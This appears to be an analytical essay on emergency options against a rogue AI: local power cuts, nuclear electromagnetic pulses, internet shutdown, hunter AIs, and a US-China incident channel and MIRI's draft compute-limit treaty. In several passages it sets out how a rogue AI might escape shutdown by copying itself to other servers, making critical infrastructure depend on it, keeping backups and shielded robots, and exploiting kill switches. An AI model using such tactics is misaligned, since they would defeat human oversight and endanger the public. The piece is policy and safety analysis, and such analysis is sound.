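A company can switch off its own data centre, and a grid operator or a government may be able to cut the supply from outside. Most large data centres have batteries and generators, which whoever cuts the supply would also have to disable. Cutting power locally still does far less damage than a global measure. Vermeer suggests that authorities who can identify the machines concerned might cut the power to a group of data centres or a region instead of using nuclear weapons.

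But a system may not stay in one place. Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, as Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out, and a rogue AI trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to other servers it could access. If its files took up one terabyte, each copy would take about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second. If people needed three hours to find the right official and get an order to the grid operator, the system could make 13 copies one after another in that time, or thousands if each copy also copied itself.

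Each copy needs a machine that can run it. The most capable models need many specialised chips, and far fewer places have those than have ordinary computers. If people already had a list of these places and could contact whoever controlled the chips, they might shut down every suitable site within hours. Without a list, they would have to search for the sites while the AI was spreading. Stored copies would survive even a complete shutdown, and someone would have to find them before turning the machines back on.

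The system could make itself harder to switch off by becoming useful. If hospitals, banks and power companies depended on the data centres it ran on, officials would hesitate to cut power to them, and a delay of a few hours might give the system enough time.

### Days: nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can send damaging voltages through wires and circuits over a wide area. Vermeer considers whether such pulses could destroy the electronics a rogue AI runs on. He assumes the AI has spread or soon will, that it threatens catastrophe, and that it can survive without people to maintain it.

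The pulse is strong over only part of the area it reaches. He estimates that a single explosion would expose about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, to more than three quarters of the maximum strength. Covering the contiguous United States this strongly would take about 50 to 100 explosions. For a tenth of the world's land, the number is:

(150,000,000 km² × 0.1) ÷ 100,000 km² = 150

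These explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. Nobody knows how long that takes, so the attack may not fit into a takeoff lasting a few days.

The damage the pulses would do is also very uncertain. A metal-sided building without windows reduces the field inside about tenfold, and many modern devices have some protection against voltage surges. Vermeer thinks the buildings housing the largest computing facilities may be particularly well shielded. The real effect probably can't be known without setting off a pulse.

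Power lines may be more vulnerable than computers. Damaging the grid could cut off the AI's electricity, but people would also lose power and much of their ability to communicate. If the AI had shielded robots or good backups, the attack might harm its opponents more than it harmed the AI. An AI that expected such an attack would have reason to prepare both.

Other countries might also respond with nuclear weapons. The United States would be using its nuclear arsenal to cripple their infrastructure, which would look like a first strike unless it had convinced them otherwise beforehand. Smith and colleagues based their exercise on the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president. Such a committee could not responsibly recommend this option until it was confident about the cause of the crisis, which took a week to establish in the exercise.

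Vermeer concludes that the pulses may not be a viable option. The United States probably has enough weapons to attack a limited number of known sites, but if officials know which data centres to attack, they can probably cut the power to them instead. Otherwise, they need the much larger attack, which is less likely to work and more likely to start a war.

### Days: shutting down the internet

The aim of shutting down the internet would be to keep an AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. But the internet has no central switch. It consists of many separate networks that exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and its designers made it hard to break.

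One approach is to get the biggest network companies to stop announcing routes to their addresses. If all of them did so at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and there is no published list of them. Monitoring systems would detect the disruption and might automatically reverse it. A capable AI might also find new routes through smaller or private networks.

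Another approach is to disrupt the system that translates names, such as those of websites, into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 top-level servers. Nine are headquartered in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks this may be the most manageable way to disrupt the internet. But smaller servers keep temporary copies of the information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, nearly a quarter of Vinge's 100 hours. An AI could also keep its own list of numerical addresses. The names exist for people's convenience, so losing them might affect people more than the AI.

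Disconnecting the physical links would be more thorough, but there are too many. Networks connect to one another through more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Cutting off the few exchange points that carry a very large share of the traffic could slow an AI's communication considerably. Closing all of them would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and satellites and private links would still work.

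None of these methods removes an AI from the machines it already occupies. People would have to find and erase its copies without using the internet. Industrial control systems, banks, emergency services and armed forces also depend on the internet, and losing it would severely disrupt any that had not prepared. A shutdown might even help an AI planning a takeover if its copies could act independently, because they would rely less on constant communication than people do.

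A partial shutdown might still help early on. If an AI had reached three countries and was about to reach a hundred, delaying it by a day could give people time to cut the power in those three. The same delay would achieve much less against an AI that already had copies everywhere.

### Using AI against AI

Vermeer discusses two kinds of program that might counter a rogue AI. One, which his colleague Edward Geist calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs. The other, a "hunter/killer AI", would find and erase copies of the rogue AI.

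Neither exists in the form Vermeer describes. The vermin would have to adapt quickly enough to survive on machines that the rogue AI was defending. Ideally they would have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but the AI might find and use it. He suggests that people might accept vermin without a kill switch, because stopping the AI would matter more than cleaning up.

The hunter creates a harder problem because it must be independent and capable enough to beat a powerful opponent while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. Restrictions may slow the hunter down so much that it loses, but without them it may become a second rogue AI.

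The hunter's main advantage would be hardware. It could have whole data centres to itself, while a rogue AI might have to steal processing power from many scattered machines. Vermeer thinks this could make up for the restrictions, if capability depends on computing power. That seems more plausible against an escaped model of ordinary ability than against a system in a hard takeoff, which might already be running in a large data centre. Such a system might also improve much faster than the hunter. In the example where each generation takes half as long as the last, the tenth generation arrives less than two days after the fifth. If ability doubles each time, the tenth would be 32 times as capable as a hunter based on the fifth.

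An aligned superintelligence that was already running when the rogue system appeared might do much better, but developers would have to solve alignment to build one.

Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. He suggests combining all three. A hunter could attack first, an internet shutdown could then keep the remaining copies from spreading, and nuclear pulses would be the last resort. The hunter needs to come before the shutdown if it travels through the internet, because it couldn't reach new machines afterward. He warns that even this combination might not be enough.

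### What people could prepare beforehand

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, that planning and coordination before a crisis would give people better options, and that preventing the crisis is extremely important because the tools are so poor. He studied only a few measures and calls his analysis preliminary, so it doesn't prove that no good emergency measure exists. But a hard takeoff would make nearly every problem he describes worse, since most of his options depend on people agreeing quickly.

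Governments could agree now on whom to call in an AI emergency. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government called it "AI" in the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A channel could help a government explain that it was fighting an AI and not attacking the other country. It would need to keep working if somebody shut down the internet.

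The channel is still mostly a plan. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff it, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November and called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control.

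The choice of threshold could determine whether an alert comes in time. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Triolo's test would produce many more alerts, and officials might stop taking them seriously. Triolo also pointed out that each country first needs a system that makes its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise a government might have nothing to pass on until the company noticed, which took OpenAI nine days in July.

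Governments could also try to make themselves harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States neither to race for general AI nor to slow progress towards it. Drawing on measures that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry, it recommends a more resilient AI industry and better ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Its main concern is war between states. Resilience would help against a rogue AI if it let hospitals and power companies manage without the internet for a week. But AI services that kept running when data centres failed would also be harder to shut down on purpose.

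The RAND paper on safeguards argues that people could protect critical infrastructure even against a superintelligence, using methods such as physical isolation and cryptography. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* replies that human attackers have already defeated many of these methods, and that the repeated security reviews the RAND paper calls for could take years. But it adds that the approach, if it worked, would have the great advantage of protecting people from anyone's AI, including one that a careless developer had released.

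### MIRI's draft agreement

A much more ambitious plan is to prevent the takeoff. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They belong to MIRI's technical governance team. Their agreement limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers can use to train a model:

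| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

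To enforce the limits, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and track new ones as factories made them. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the prohibited level, but only two weeks to reach the monitored one.

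This monitoring would also make an emergency shutdown much easier, because inspectors would know where the chips were. However, Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system existed, governments would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them, and nobody can reliably predict which model will be the first dangerous one.

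They also want to restrict some AI research, since better methods produce equally capable models with fewer operations. They cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take 10²². Monitoring under the agreement would then have to cover ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually people's own computers.

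A completely new method could undermine the agreement sooner. Byrnes expects researchers to train his brain-like AI on about ten strong chips in a couple of weeks. Neither of the agreement's limits would apply, because the training would use fewer than 16 chips and, if they were H100s running at half speed, fewer than 10²² operations. The agreement would have to rely on its research restrictions, enforced through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues accept that their limits would not hold up against methods that need far less computing power, but they believe the agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, while AI still depends on large numbers of chips.

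The most immediate objection is that governments don't want it. Scher and colleagues admit this and propose starting with smaller steps that build confidence. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the US and China allow. In November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

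The agreement would also have serious drawbacks. People would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might reveal secrets. If a superintelligence would have been safe, the world would have halted AI development for decades over a false alarm. Scher and colleagues reply that no government would accept a 10% chance of human extinction from any other technology. This is a strong argument if the risk is that high and the agreement would remove most of it. Someone who expects AI to progress slowly could reasonably prefer to wait for better evidence. In a hard takeoff, though, the evidence might arrive too late to negotiate an agreement.

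Each government would also suspect the other of cheating by hiding chips, so the agreement relies on inspections and on each side's own intelligence services. It leaves existing chips in use, so a country that openly broke it might build a superintelligence quickly. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version as a compromise, to preserve safe uses of AI.

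Critics also worry about authoritarian government, since officials would monitor computers and track researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the current path is worse, because it could leave an aligned superintelligence under the control of one to ten people. They suggest shared control between countries, narrow legal powers and openness about how officials use them. Their comparison is less convincing if nobody is close to building a superintelligence, because people would then accept the surveillance without avoiding the greater danger. The emergency measures also concentrate power, because somebody would need the authority to turn off data centres or the internet within hours. A president with that authority could use it against political opponents by claiming that an AI had escaped.
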